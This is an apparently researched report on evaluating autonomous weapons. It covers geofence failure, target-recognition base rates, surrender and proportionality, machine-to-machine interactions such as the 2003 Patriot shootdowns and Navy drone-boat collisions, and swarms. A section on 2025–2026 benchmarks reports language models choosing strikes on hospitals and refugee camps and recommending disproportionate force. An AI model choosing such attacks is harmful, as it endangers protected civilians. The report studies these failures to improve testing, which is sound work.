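The radar-search aircraft is approved for use in clear daylight. Twelve minutes into its flight, an opponent jams satellite navigation, and the aircraft switches to navigating by matching the ground to its map, which its approval allows. Then fog drifts in from a river. The fog makes vehicles harder to recognise and hides the ground, so the aircraft also loses its backup navigation.

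The wind is blowing toward the eastern boundary, and the aircraft's estimate of it is wrong by 2 metres per second. The aircraft's position error therefore grows by 120 metres a minute. If the error started near zero, it would use up the 100-metre allowance in 50 seconds. A detector that requires ten alarms in a row leaves the aircraft 40 seconds to act.

None of the simple fallbacks is enough by itself. The aircraft cannot stop, and if it circles it will keep drifting. Jamming may block a request for help, and the aircraft cannot reliably navigate home. A better design would first disable the attack function, which has little downside because the aircraft can enable it again if conditions improve. It would then turn away from the boundary and climb to try to find clear air. If it still could not determine its position, it would disarm the warhead and land on the emptiest ground it could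 find.

When fog and jamming of satellite navigation occur together, a poorly performing aircraft keeps searching, drifts outside its boundary and attacks a vehicle there, while its log places the attack inside. Testers who tried jamming only in clear air, and fog only with working satellite navigation, would miss this problem. A plan that covered every pair of conditions would include this combination.

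### A fire in Oregon

A weapon can also damage its surroundings without attacking the wrong target. According to The Daily Upside, an Anduril interceptor drone, designed to bring down other drones, crashed in Oregon in August 2025 and caused a 22-acre (9-hectare) fire. Sherwood News places the fire at a California airport, but it may have confused the crash with damage to an Anduril jet in California that month. Both accounts rely on The Wall Street Journal.

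Anduril replied that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. Luckey did not deny the fire, but argued that a small one was to be expected when testing weapons against drones with lithium batteries. He added that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons.

He also said that the fire covered 0.0002 per cent of the test site. If it burned 22 acres, the site would have to cover 11 million acres, an area larger than Switzerland. He may have been counting the airspace, or the percentage may be wrong. Either way, the share of the site that burned is a poor measure, because the same fire looks less serious on a larger site.

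Luckey argues more convincingly that testing is supposed to expose failures, and a test range is a much better place for a fire than a farming district. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is incomplete without the number of weapons fired there. A more useful measure would be fires per thousand flights, along with the area burned and how dry the ground was. If one flight in 2,000 started a fire, a force that launched 10,000 interceptors over similar ground should expect about five fires.

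A drone can start a fire when it crashes, whatever it was built for. The Oregon broadcaster KLCC reported in *Defense Contractor Stops Drone Testing After Crash, Fire In Pendleton* (2018) that a reconnaissance drone crashed soon after take-off and set wheat stubble alight. Firefighters contained the fire fairly easily, and the contractor stopped testing. The stated conditions of use should therefore include how dry the ground is.

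Labels for a weapon's intended effect can obscure the risk from falling wreckage. Eglin Air Force Base's *Falcon Peak highlights need to counter UAS threat* calls Anduril's Anvil interceptor a "low-collateral defeat drone". Two machines with batteries can still fall on whatever is below, even though knocking a drone out of the sky may well cause less damage than firing an explosive missile at it.

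### Do the ratings separate good systems from bad?

Three of the criteria that Christen and colleagues propose deal most directly with these matters.

| Criterion and core question | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constraining the System in Time and Space:** "Can the system be temporally and geographically constrained?" | Both limits exist, are well defined and error free, and the user intends to use them; lethal force is brief and highly constrained | Only one limit exists, the user does not intend to use both, or limits are unclear, untested or open to unlikely errors | Neither limit exists, planned uses set few or no limits, or errors are likely |
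| **Autarchy:** "Does the system operate in a largely autarkic manner?" | The system is not self-sufficient, and someone can physically cut its energy supply at any time | It runs by itself for a limited, known time, and people can always intervene | It runs by itself for long periods, and people cannot intervene for more than very brief intervals |
| **Environmental Effects:** How might using the system affect nature and wildlife? | Impact is very low and very short-term, and the assessment takes account of environmental rules | There is some risk of temporary effects, perhaps with minor public reaction | There is a risk of long-term effects that nobody can mitigate or prevent, with a stronger public reaction |

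The first criterion separates a weapon with limits from one that can roam indefinitely, but it is much less useful for comparing two weapons that both have limits. Any geofence could conceivably fail, so a strict evaluator would rate nearly all of them amber, including one that fails once in 10,000 flights and one that fails once in 50. A lenient evaluator might rate both green. The better and worse aircraft in the fog have the same boundary and time limit, so they could easily receive the same colour. The rating also depends on what the user intends, so it can change even if the weapon does not.

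The autarchy criterion combines energy supply with people's ability to intervene. The radar-search aircraft cannot be rated green, because nobody can unplug it in flight. Its short battery life suggests amber, but amber also requires that people can always intervene, and they cannot if jamming blocks the radio link. It does not clearly fit red either, since it cannot fly for long. Less energy is also not always safer, because an aircraft without the reserve to fly home may come down on a road. Evaluators would learn more by rating endurance and the ability to intervene separately.

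The "Environmental effects" criterion covers harms including pollution, noise, chemical spills and harm to wildlife, but does not mention fire. The Oregon fire would probably rate amber if the vegetation grew back. The criterion concerns nature and wildlife, so it excludes damage to buildings, although the legal rule of proportionality counts damage to civilian objects. A separate criterion, "risk of severe accidents", covers harm to society as a whole, and a weapon rates green on it if the effects stay "on an individual level". A weapon that burned down one family's farm could therefore rate amber for the damage to the fields and green for the loss of the house.

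## Behaviour toward civilians and other bystanders

A bystander is anyone who neither operates an autonomous weapon nor is a lawful target of it. That includes farmers, drivers and some soldiers, because the law protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to defend themselves. A weapon could mistake a bystander for a target, injure one while attacking something else, or frighten one into running into danger.

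Evaluators can divide a weapon's behaviour toward civilians and other bystanders into four tasks. A weapon may do well at one and badly at another, so each needs its own measure.

| Task | Measure | How testers could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising protected people and objects | Share of them that the weapon flags as targets, counted separately for civilians, the wounded and people surrendering | Unarmed flights past civilian vehicles and actors |
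| Estimating who else an attack would harm | Share of trials in which more people were in danger than the weapon estimated | Staged scenes with a known number of people |
| Holding back | Share of attacks that the weapon breaks off after a bystander appears, by seconds left before impact | Dummies that move into the danger area during an attack run |
| Being understandable to people nearby | Share of untrained volunteers who do what would keep them safe | Unarmed trials without a briefing |

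### How many flagged vehicles are radars?

Suppose the radar-search aircraft's software flags 95 per cent of radars and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. In the search area, the software would flag on average 9.5 of the 10 radars and 9.9 of the 990 civilian vehicles, so about 49 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be radars. If the aircraft attacked a flagged vehicle at random, it would be slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a radar.

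The general formula is:

share of flagged vehicles that are radars = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate (0.95), f is the false-alarm rate (0.01), and p is the proportion of all vehicles that are radars (0.01). If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001 and the detection rate stays the same, the software flags about one civilian vehicle per mission, and the share of flagged vehicles that are radars rises to about 91 per cent.

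The proportion of radars matters as much as the software does:

| Radars per 1,000 vehicles | Share with 1% false alarms | Share with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 | 9% | 49% |

A manufacturer that tests its software on equal numbers of radars and civilian vehicles could truthfully report that 99 per cent of flagged vehicles were radars. In the search area, where civilian vehicles far outnumber radars, about half the vehicles flagged by the same software would be civilian.

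Overall accuracy is even less informative. The software with 1 per cent false alarms classifies just under 99 per cent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Software that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 99 per cent, because 990 of the vehicles are civilian.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of software that finds drones in heat images, reports the false discovery rate, the share of detections that are false. For the radar search, that rate is 51 per cent. The rate depends on the mix of objects, so evaluators can't apply a rate from one set of images to a different place.

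The mix of radars and civilian vehicles can also change during a mission. If the aircraft destroyed everything it flagged and then searched again, on average half a radar would remain among 980 civilian vehicles. If errors on the two passes were independent, fewer than one in 20 of the newly flagged vehicles would be radars. In practice the errors would be related, since a van that looked nothing like a radar on the first pass probably won't look like one on the second, but a long search still becomes more dangerous as the real targets run out.

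A low share does not automatically make a weapon unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they are inherently indiscriminate, argues that an anti-tank weapon's risk of mistaking heavy construction vehicles for tanks may rule out particular uses without ruling out the weapon. A commander might still use it lawfully if destroying the tanks is important enough, no available weapon discriminates better, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. This is reasonable for a weapon that makes occasional mistakes, but a commander who expects half her strikes to hit civilian vehicles would struggle to show that she did everything feasible to verify the targets.

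### Why a sensor may not show who is protected

Radar vehicles are military by nature, so recognising one largely establishes its status, but a person's status can depend on what he is doing and why. Additional Protocol I protects a fighter from attack if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is incapacitated by wounds or sickness and cannot defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The law also protects military medics and chaplains, as well as civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

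Suppose a heat sensor shows a soldier lying still in a field. He may be asleep, aiming a rifle, or unconscious from loss of blood. The law generally permits an attack on him in the first two cases and forbids it in the third, but all three may look the same from the air. A man with a rifle could be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his animals. A better camera would help in some of these cases, but it could not show what the man did an hour ago or why he is carrying the rifle.

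Uniforms make it easier to tell soldiers from civilians in wars between states. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that this recognition can become less reliable if uniforms change after training. They give no error rates, but evaluators could measure the effect by repeating the recognition test whenever either side changes its uniforms. In many civil wars, some fighters wear no uniform. Prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes, would avoid many of these cases, but a weapon that attacks only vehicles can still encounter a surrendering crew.

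### Recognising surrender and injury

A soldier who wants to surrender has to make that clear, so a weapon does not need to infer his intent. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists several recognised signals: laying down arms and raising hands, showing a white flag, or declaring surrender aloud. Aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. The paper asserts that machines can reliably recognise such signals and that some existing systems already do.

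Such assertions are more common than measurements of accuracy. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and people out of action as problems that range from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". It gives an easy example, in which standard software finds the protective markings on the tents and trucks of a military field hospital. Recognising a wounded man who is face down in a ditch is harder than recognising a painted symbol designed to be seen.

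*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes training software on combat videos from the internet to identify people who are actively fighting and treat everyone else as protected. This is a sensible default because software that cannot interpret a scene should then hold back. The paper also calls for an even balance of combatants and non-combatants, and of day and night footage. Balanced data may help training, but a test with equal numbers of combatants and non-combatants would have the same weakness as the test with equal numbers of radars and civilian vehicles. Videos that people choose to post may also contain few failed or ambiguous surrenders.

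Recognising surrender matters more when targets have more time to surrender. *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), argues that a weapon unable to recognise surrender could still be ethical to use if its targets have little time to surrender between launch and impact. A missile that arrives in 20 seconds gives them little opportunity. The radar-search aircraft may fly for half an hour, so a crew could abandon its vehicle and raise a white flag long before the attack. Testers should stage surrenders at different times, distances and angles, and record how often the aircraft attacks anyway.

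Injury is harder to recognise because a wounded soldier may give no signal. The law protects people who "should be recognized" as out of action, and it judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* infers that a pilot has a lighter duty than an infantryman who can hear the wounded scream. But attackers must also choose their weapons with care for civilians and do what is feasible to check their targets. Without these further duties, a force could reduce its obligations by buying weapons with poor sensors. The article adds that an attacker who cannot recognise incapacitated people may attack only those who are clearly not incapacitated.

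### Proportionality

The proportionality judgement weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. A sensor can help estimate the harm by counting people near the target, but it cannot measure the advantage, which depends on the military plan.

Suppose three civilians are standing near a radar that protects an enemy airfield. Destroying the radar an hour before a major air raid might save several aircrews, but destroying it after the raid might achieve very little. The weapon's camera would show the same scene both times. There is also no agreed number of civilian deaths that saving an aircrew would justify, so more data would not reduce the comparison to a calculation.

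States and experts disagree about whether a machine may make any of these judgements. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two ways to read the law. If the law regulates only effects, a military may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual effects are lawful. If the law also requires people to evaluate and judge, a machine that produced the same effects would not satisfy it.

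A commander can decide how much civilian harm an attack would justify and leave the weapon only to count the people near the target. For example, she might decide that destroying a particular type of radar vehicle would not justify harming any civilian, and forbid an attack if the aircraft detects anyone within 30 metres of it. Her decision could still become outdated during the flight, which is another reason to put a time limit on the attack.

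The limit she sets also affects how much counting errors matter. Suppose the aircraft misses one person in five, and three people are standing near the radar. If it may attack only when it sees nobody, it will wrongly attack less than 1 per cent of the time, because it would have to miss all three. If it may attack when it sees up to two people, it will wrongly attack 49 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the aircraft misses each person independently, which would be false if all three were under the same roof. The stricter limit also protects a person standing alone less than it protects a group of three, because the aircraft would miss that person 20 per cent of the time.

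### Holding back and being understood

A weapon may detect a bystander too late to stop. Suppose the radar-search aircraft cannot pull out in the last four seconds of its dive, and its warhead is dangerous within 30 metres. Someone running at 5 metres per second can cover 20 metres in that time. The aircraft therefore has to check a radius of 50 metres before those four seconds begin, or about 86 metres if a car could approach at 50 kilometres per hour. As with the fog detector, testers should count needless aborts as well as attacks that the aircraft should have aborted but did not.

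People nearby can protect themselves only if they understand what is happening. A driver parked beside a radar may not notice a small aircraft or know that it is targeting the radar. A siren would warn him, but it would also warn the radar crew. Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, so commanders can sometimes withhold a warning to preserve surprise.

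If a weapon's software recognises raised hands but not a white flag, a radar crew that waves a flag to surrender may be killed. Testers could ask volunteers to surrender to an unarmed aircraft without telling them how, then count how many succeed. Christen and colleagues have a criterion for whether people can understand a robot, but it does not apply to robots that are not meant to interact with people beyond basic warnings or collision avoidance. Surrender is plainly an interaction, but a weapon's designers may not think of it as one.

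### How the Zurich schema words these criteria

Five of the Zurich criteria deal most directly with people and targets.

| Criterion | Core question | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeting** | Can it tell lawful targets from unlawful ones "in a reliable, transparent, and controllable manner"? | All three qualities are sufficient | Targeting is unreliable, opaque or uncontrollable |
| **Lawfulness of behavior more generally** | Is behaviour "subject to human supervision or control" when a decision requires a proportionality assessment? | Human control is guaranteed for every such assessment | Such assessments are certain to arise and human control is not guaranteed |
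| **Non-trained humans in operation environment** | "What kind of humans may the system encounter", and under which circumstances should it meet them? | A thorough assessment anticipates no hazardous encounters | It is very difficult to assess whom the system may meet |
| **Dilemma behavior** | "Will the system operate under conditions where ethical dilemmas may occur", and does it have justified procedures? | It can warn operators to some degree, and acts as a trained professional would | Its choices are unjustifiable, unpredictable or too opaque |
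| **Respectful behavior** | Does it "avoid behavior that may be perceived as inappropriate by humans"? | Testers have tried it in a fair range of realistic scenarios | There is evidence of disrespect in a variety of conditions |

Under the targeting criterion, evaluators assess reliability, transparency and human control separately. This is useful because a weapon could be very reliable for reasons nobody can explain. But the rating does not include the mix of civilian and military objects the weapon would encounter. One evaluator might therefore call a 1 per cent false alarm rate sufficient, while another might notice that half the flagged vehicles would be civilian if civilian vehicles far outnumbered military ones.

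The lawfulness criterion concerns who makes the judgement. The officer's 30-metre rule might be rated green if it covers every attack and someone can withdraw permission when the military situation changes. If jamming could cut the radio link, amber seems more likely, because an unexpected case might arise when nobody could intervene.

The criterion for untrained people only requires evaluators to check the instructions for use. An aircraft that never detects pedestrians could therefore rate green if its instructions restrict it to an area where the assessment anticipates no hazardous encounters. An aircraft could also rate red despite reliably avoiding pedestrians, if it is used in a town where nobody knows who will be present. Because the criterion measures how well the buyer has studied the place, evaluators need a separate test of what the weapon does when it encounters someone.

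The wording on dilemmas fits rescue robots better than weapons. An amber rating for stopping makes sense when two people are trapped and a robot could save one of them. For the radar-search aircraft, breaking off an attack is often the right choice, and that choice could still be rated green if a trained soldier would do the same.

The criterion of respectful behaviour applies only to systems designed for emotional interaction, such as a robot that comforts disaster victims. Christen and colleagues' examples include an autonomous car that slows down as it passes road workers. The criterion would probably not cover a drone that repeatedly dives over a village, even though it may terrify people without hitting anyone.

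### Are soldiers the right yardstick?

Trabucco notes in *Beyond the Ban* that much of the legal debate is about whether autonomous weapons can respect the basic rules at all. Another approach compares them with soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do.

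One argument for autonomous weapons is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot before he is sure of his target, but a commander who is willing to lose a robot can let it wait. This could reduce civilian deaths even if the robot saw no better than the soldier.

Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to act without anger or panic. He thinks they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Such thinking may have contributed to the 1988 incident in which a US warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record violations by anyone on the battlefield, and their presence might deter some.

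Arkin did not claim that such machines existed. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He listed recognising people who were out of action among the unsolved problems, and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a later article, he recommended restricting such weapons to intense wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone.

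Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, had already challenged this kind of optimism in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He argued that sensors could not adequately separate civilians from combatants, and that programmers had no usable definition of a civilian to code, because the law defines civilians as people who are not combatants. Even with perfect sensors, he wrote, machines would lack the common sense to interpret a situation. Software that looks for active fighters and protects everyone else partly solves the definition problem, but it does not help much with common sense, since someone still has to decide whether a man with a rifle is fighting.

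Sharkey accepted that computers could help choose a munition that does less damage, but he objected to letting them decide whether an attack was worth the civilian harm.

Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons on moral grounds that better performance would not remove. In *Robots and respect*, he concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. But he bases the rule of distinction on the respect people owe one another, even in war, and argues that leaving the killing to a machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

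*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* replies with a standard based on conduct. An attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine would meet this standard if it acted as a responsible combatant would. Evaluators could test for much of that conduct, but neither the standard nor any trial of the weapon will persuade someone who thinks respect requires a person to make the decision.

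In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons without relying on the total number of lives saved. For them, it is crucial whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly. This matters because a simple count of total deaths would favour a weapon that saved many soldiers but killed a few more civilians.

Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, agrees with Arkin that machines could comply better with humanitarian law, but doubts that states will invest enough to make them do so. She calls for test measures and scenarios based on that law. She also points out that people carefully planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms in current wars, and the software did what they asked. Using robots that don't panic would therefore not have prevented those harms.

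Soldiers can be a useful comparison, but their error rate cannot replace the legal requirements. Arkin himself says that the law forbids these weapons until they show adequate distinction and proportionality. Machines with a lower error rate can also make more wrongful attacks in total if they are used more often. For example, soldiers might wrongly attack two civilians in every 1,000 encounters, and machines only one. If the machines are so cheap that an army uses them in 100,000 encounters instead of 10,000, wrongful attacks would rise from 20 to 100.

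### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of language models provide some evidence, though a radar-search aircraft would not normally use these models for recognition. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models that can interpret images direct a team of defending drones, and each confuses civilian and hostile drones at least once. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) gives examples of a low-cost model sending defenders after civilian camera drones while a stronger model leaves them alone. These examples show mistakes about machines and do not give an error rate for recognising people.

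*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured which targets models choose when the targets are already identified. The study ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

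LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian strike in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run, respectively. Even for LLaMA-3.1, this was less than 2 per cent of the 252 choices in a run, but a single deliberate strike on a hospital is a grave violation. The menu may have encouraged such choices by listing civilian targets as ordinary options. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three historical attacks, and found that the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them. He uses these figures to compare models, not to predict deaths.

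*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Its compliance score is the number of lawful recommendations divided by the number of opportunities to break a legal constraint.

| Models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
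| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent. Models that mentioned the relevant legal constraint more often also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think that most violations occurred because the model failed to identify the constraint. Refusal rates did not reliably predict compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 per cent, but Claude had the higher score.

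Three military law experts turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used these to mark the answers by majority vote. Those three models were also among the nine tested, so the marking could have favoured them. Someone would have to give trained soldiers the same scenarios and have people mark the answers to find out whether soldiers would score below 92 per cent.

The results for small models matter most for a weapon that has to carry its own computer. On a gaming laptop, Llama-3.2-3B took about 27 seconds per decision, during which the radar-search aircraft would fly more than 500 metres. Compressing the model to a quarter of its usual numerical precision cut the time to 17 seconds but also lowered its compliance score from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Evaluators therefore need to test the compressed version that the weapon will carry.

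## Behaviour toward other machines

Besides people, the radar-search aircraft will share its area with other machines that belong to its own side, the enemy and civilians, and different things can go wrong with each group.

| Other machine | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | A second search aircraft, an air-defence battery | Attacks on its own side, collisions, conflicting commands, two aircraft attacking the same vehicle |
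| Enemy | A decoy, a drone that hunts drones | Wasted or misdirected attacks, rapid exchanges in which each side's automatic response provokes the other's |
| Civilian | An airliner, a fishing boat | Misidentification as a threat, collisions with a crew that does not know the weapon is there |

Armed forces use "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment to try to avoid attacking their own aircraft. An IFF system sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because airliners and friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fail to give the right reply.

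Conflicting commands can be dangerous even when every machine identifies the others correctly. Christen and colleagues describe two users giving different orders that together cause harm neither intended. For example, one officer might send an aircraft home along a valley while another sends a second aircraft up the same valley.

### How two correct systems produce a bad result

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that appears when systems interact but did not appear in tests of each system alone. Daniel Trusilo's Lieber Institute post on swarms uses a stricter definition, under which the behaviour must also be hard to predict from the individual parts. His example from nature is an ant colony, in which thousands of ants build complex tunnels together.

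Two friendly machines can end up attacking each other even if each follows only two rules. Suppose a radar-search aircraft turns off its transmitters before a dive, including its IFF reply, so that the enemy cannot detect them. It also attacks any radar that locks on to it. A friendly air-defence battery nearby locks its radar on to any fast, descending object that does not reply to IFF, and fires if the object heads for the battery.

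1. The aircraft finds an enemy radar, turns off its transmitters and dives.
2. The battery detects a fast, silent, descending object and locks on.
3. The aircraft detects the lock, classifies the battery as an enemy radar and turns toward it.
4. The battery now has a silent object diving straight at it, and fires.

An autonomous aircraft that attacks threatening radars would pass a test alone, and so would an air-defence battery that stops objects behaving like missiles. When the two meet, each machine's response makes the other more likely to attack.

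An engineer who read both sets of rules side by side might well foresee this, so it may not meet Trusilo's stricter definition. But if two companies built the machines for two allied countries, perhaps nobody has both sets. The remedy, keeping the aircraft's IFF reply on during the dive, would make it safer from the battery but easier for the enemy to find.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. This resembles the third step in the example above, although the fighter had a pilot.

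The British aircraft, a Tornado, was flying back to its base in Kuwait with other coalition aircraft on 22 March, according to The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would therefore threaten the battery.

Neither crew could see what had gone wrong. FlightGlobal reports that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power but appeared to its crew to be working normally. The Patriot crew saw the jet as a dot that their system had classified as a missile, and they decided in a split second, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules.

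The British inquiry found several causes. In a statement to Parliament, the defence minister Caplin (2004) listed the failed IFF, the wide criteria that Patriot used to classify anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* adds the crew's training, the firing doctrine, Patriot's IFF procedures and "autonomous Patriot battery operation".

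"Autonomous" here probably means that the battery was working cut off from other units, not that it fired by itself, because FlightGlobal connects the battery's autonomous mode with its communications equipment. The crew fired the missile, so this engagement falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The case is still relevant because the error began with the machine's classification, and an autonomous weapon would have acted on that classification without a crew.

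The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the panel criticised the system's autonomy and thought that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also found that the systems for identifying aircraft performed poorly and that the army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the panel, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

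Giving operators a larger role would help only if they had information the machine lacked. In the Tornado case, people already made the final decision, but they had little to check the classification against. Combining sensor data might have helped more, because another radar could have tracked the jet long enough to show that it was not a missile.

The panel nonetheless called Patriot a "substantial success" and credited it with apparently shooting down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. By that count, two of the 11 objects Patriot destroyed, or 18 per cent, were allied aircraft. The risk per friendly flight was much smaller. If allied aircraft had made 20,000 flights within Patriot's range, a made-up figure, it would have shot down one in 10,000. A commander needs to know the share of destroyed objects that were friendly to judge how far to trust an engagement, while a pilot would care more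 about the risk per flight.

### Drone boats off California

Reports of US Navy drone boats colliding in 2025 describe two kinds of accident. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, found one collision between drones, during a July test off California. A boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another boat hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) calls it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. The stalled boat was a hazard to others, as Anduril's idle boats had been in May.

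In the other accident, on 23 June, a crewed boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour. The Navy told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The drone accelerated past the towboat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

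Katrina Manson gives more detail in her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally unlocked the drone boat's autonomy mode, which required the drone to stay 80 metres from all other objects. The drone sped away from the towboat while still tied to it, then swerved from side to side in front of it. The towboat's captain had no way to take control.

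This is close to a textbook case of emergent behaviour. It is sensible to keep 80 metres away to avoid collisions, and to tow a boat out of a harbour with its engine in neutral, but a boat that tries to keep its distance while under tow will pull against the rope. Neither open-water tests of the autonomy software nor towing trials with the software switched off would have revealed the problem. The rule does not explain why the drone turned back after the towboat capsized and advanced on it at speed. Manson says the reasons remain unclear.

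BlackSea built the boat, but its autonomy software came from L3Harris, which said that the operator on the dock was not its employee. An unnamed source told Jeans that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. These changes make accidental activation less likely, but they would not by themselves make the 80-metre rule safe when a boat is being towed.

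### Counting the combinations

A force with *n* types of system has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of different types to test, because each type can meet *n* − 1 others and each pair is counted once. Ten types form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225.

Software versions multiply these numbers. If each of the ten types has three versions in service, every pair of types has nine version combinations, for a total of 405. A system can also meet another of its own type, running the same version or a different one, which adds 60 pairs. Updating one type while its older versions stay in service would add another 31.

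Testing all 465 pairs once in each of the 432 combinations of conditions described earlier would take about 200,000 trials. Some failures also occur only when three systems are present, and ten types form 120 groups of three, even without counting different versions of each type.

Evaluators can skip pairs of systems that will never operate near each other or use the same radio frequencies. They can also require every system to follow common rules, such as keeping its IFF on near friendly batteries, and check each system separately. For ten systems, that takes ten sets of checks instead of the 45 needed to test every pair. But two systems can both follow the common rules and still interact badly, so evaluators would still have to test the most dangerous pairs together. They can rarely do this with enemy systems, because they do not have them.

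### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other. Even if they are all the same type, 50 drones form 1,225 pairs, and the swarm's behaviour can depend on all the drones at once. Finabel's *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025) notes that emergent behaviour may make a military swarm more effective or have unintended consequences.

Trusilo argues that unpredictability can be an advantage, because drones are harder to defend against when the enemy cannot foresee their individual movements. But evaluators probably still need to judge each drone as well as the swarm. A swarm might destroy all 10 target radars in nearly every trial, even though nobody could predict which drone would attack which radar or by what route. That result would satisfy the commander, but a single drone would still endanger an airliner that crossed its route.

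People also struggle to supervise so many machines. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* recounts how General John Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, asked an audience whether a person could make 100 separate decisions about which drones to engage. Trusilo and Burri add that existing weapons reviews are poorly suited to such questions.

Swarms depend on their radio links. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) warn in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, a report on a NATO workshop, that agents which need a connection to act as a swarm would be "severely impaired" when it fails. They expect most mobile military machines to have connection problems.

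Suppose four search aircraft each cover one strip of an area, and each takes over a neighbour's strip if it hears nothing from that neighbour for a minute. This works well when one aircraft crashes, but if an opponent jams all the radios, every aircraft treats its neighbours as lost and enters their strips, and none can warn the others. The designers could reduce the risk of collision by giving each aircraft its own height, or by making an aircraft stay in its strip when it loses contact with all its neighbours at once.

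An opponent may also interfere with messages without blocking them. Imani and Lan point out in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that the safety of a group depends on the integrity of each machine's information and of the interfaces the machines use to coordinate. Testers should therefore not only cut the swarm's links but also send it false positions and false reports of lost aircraft.

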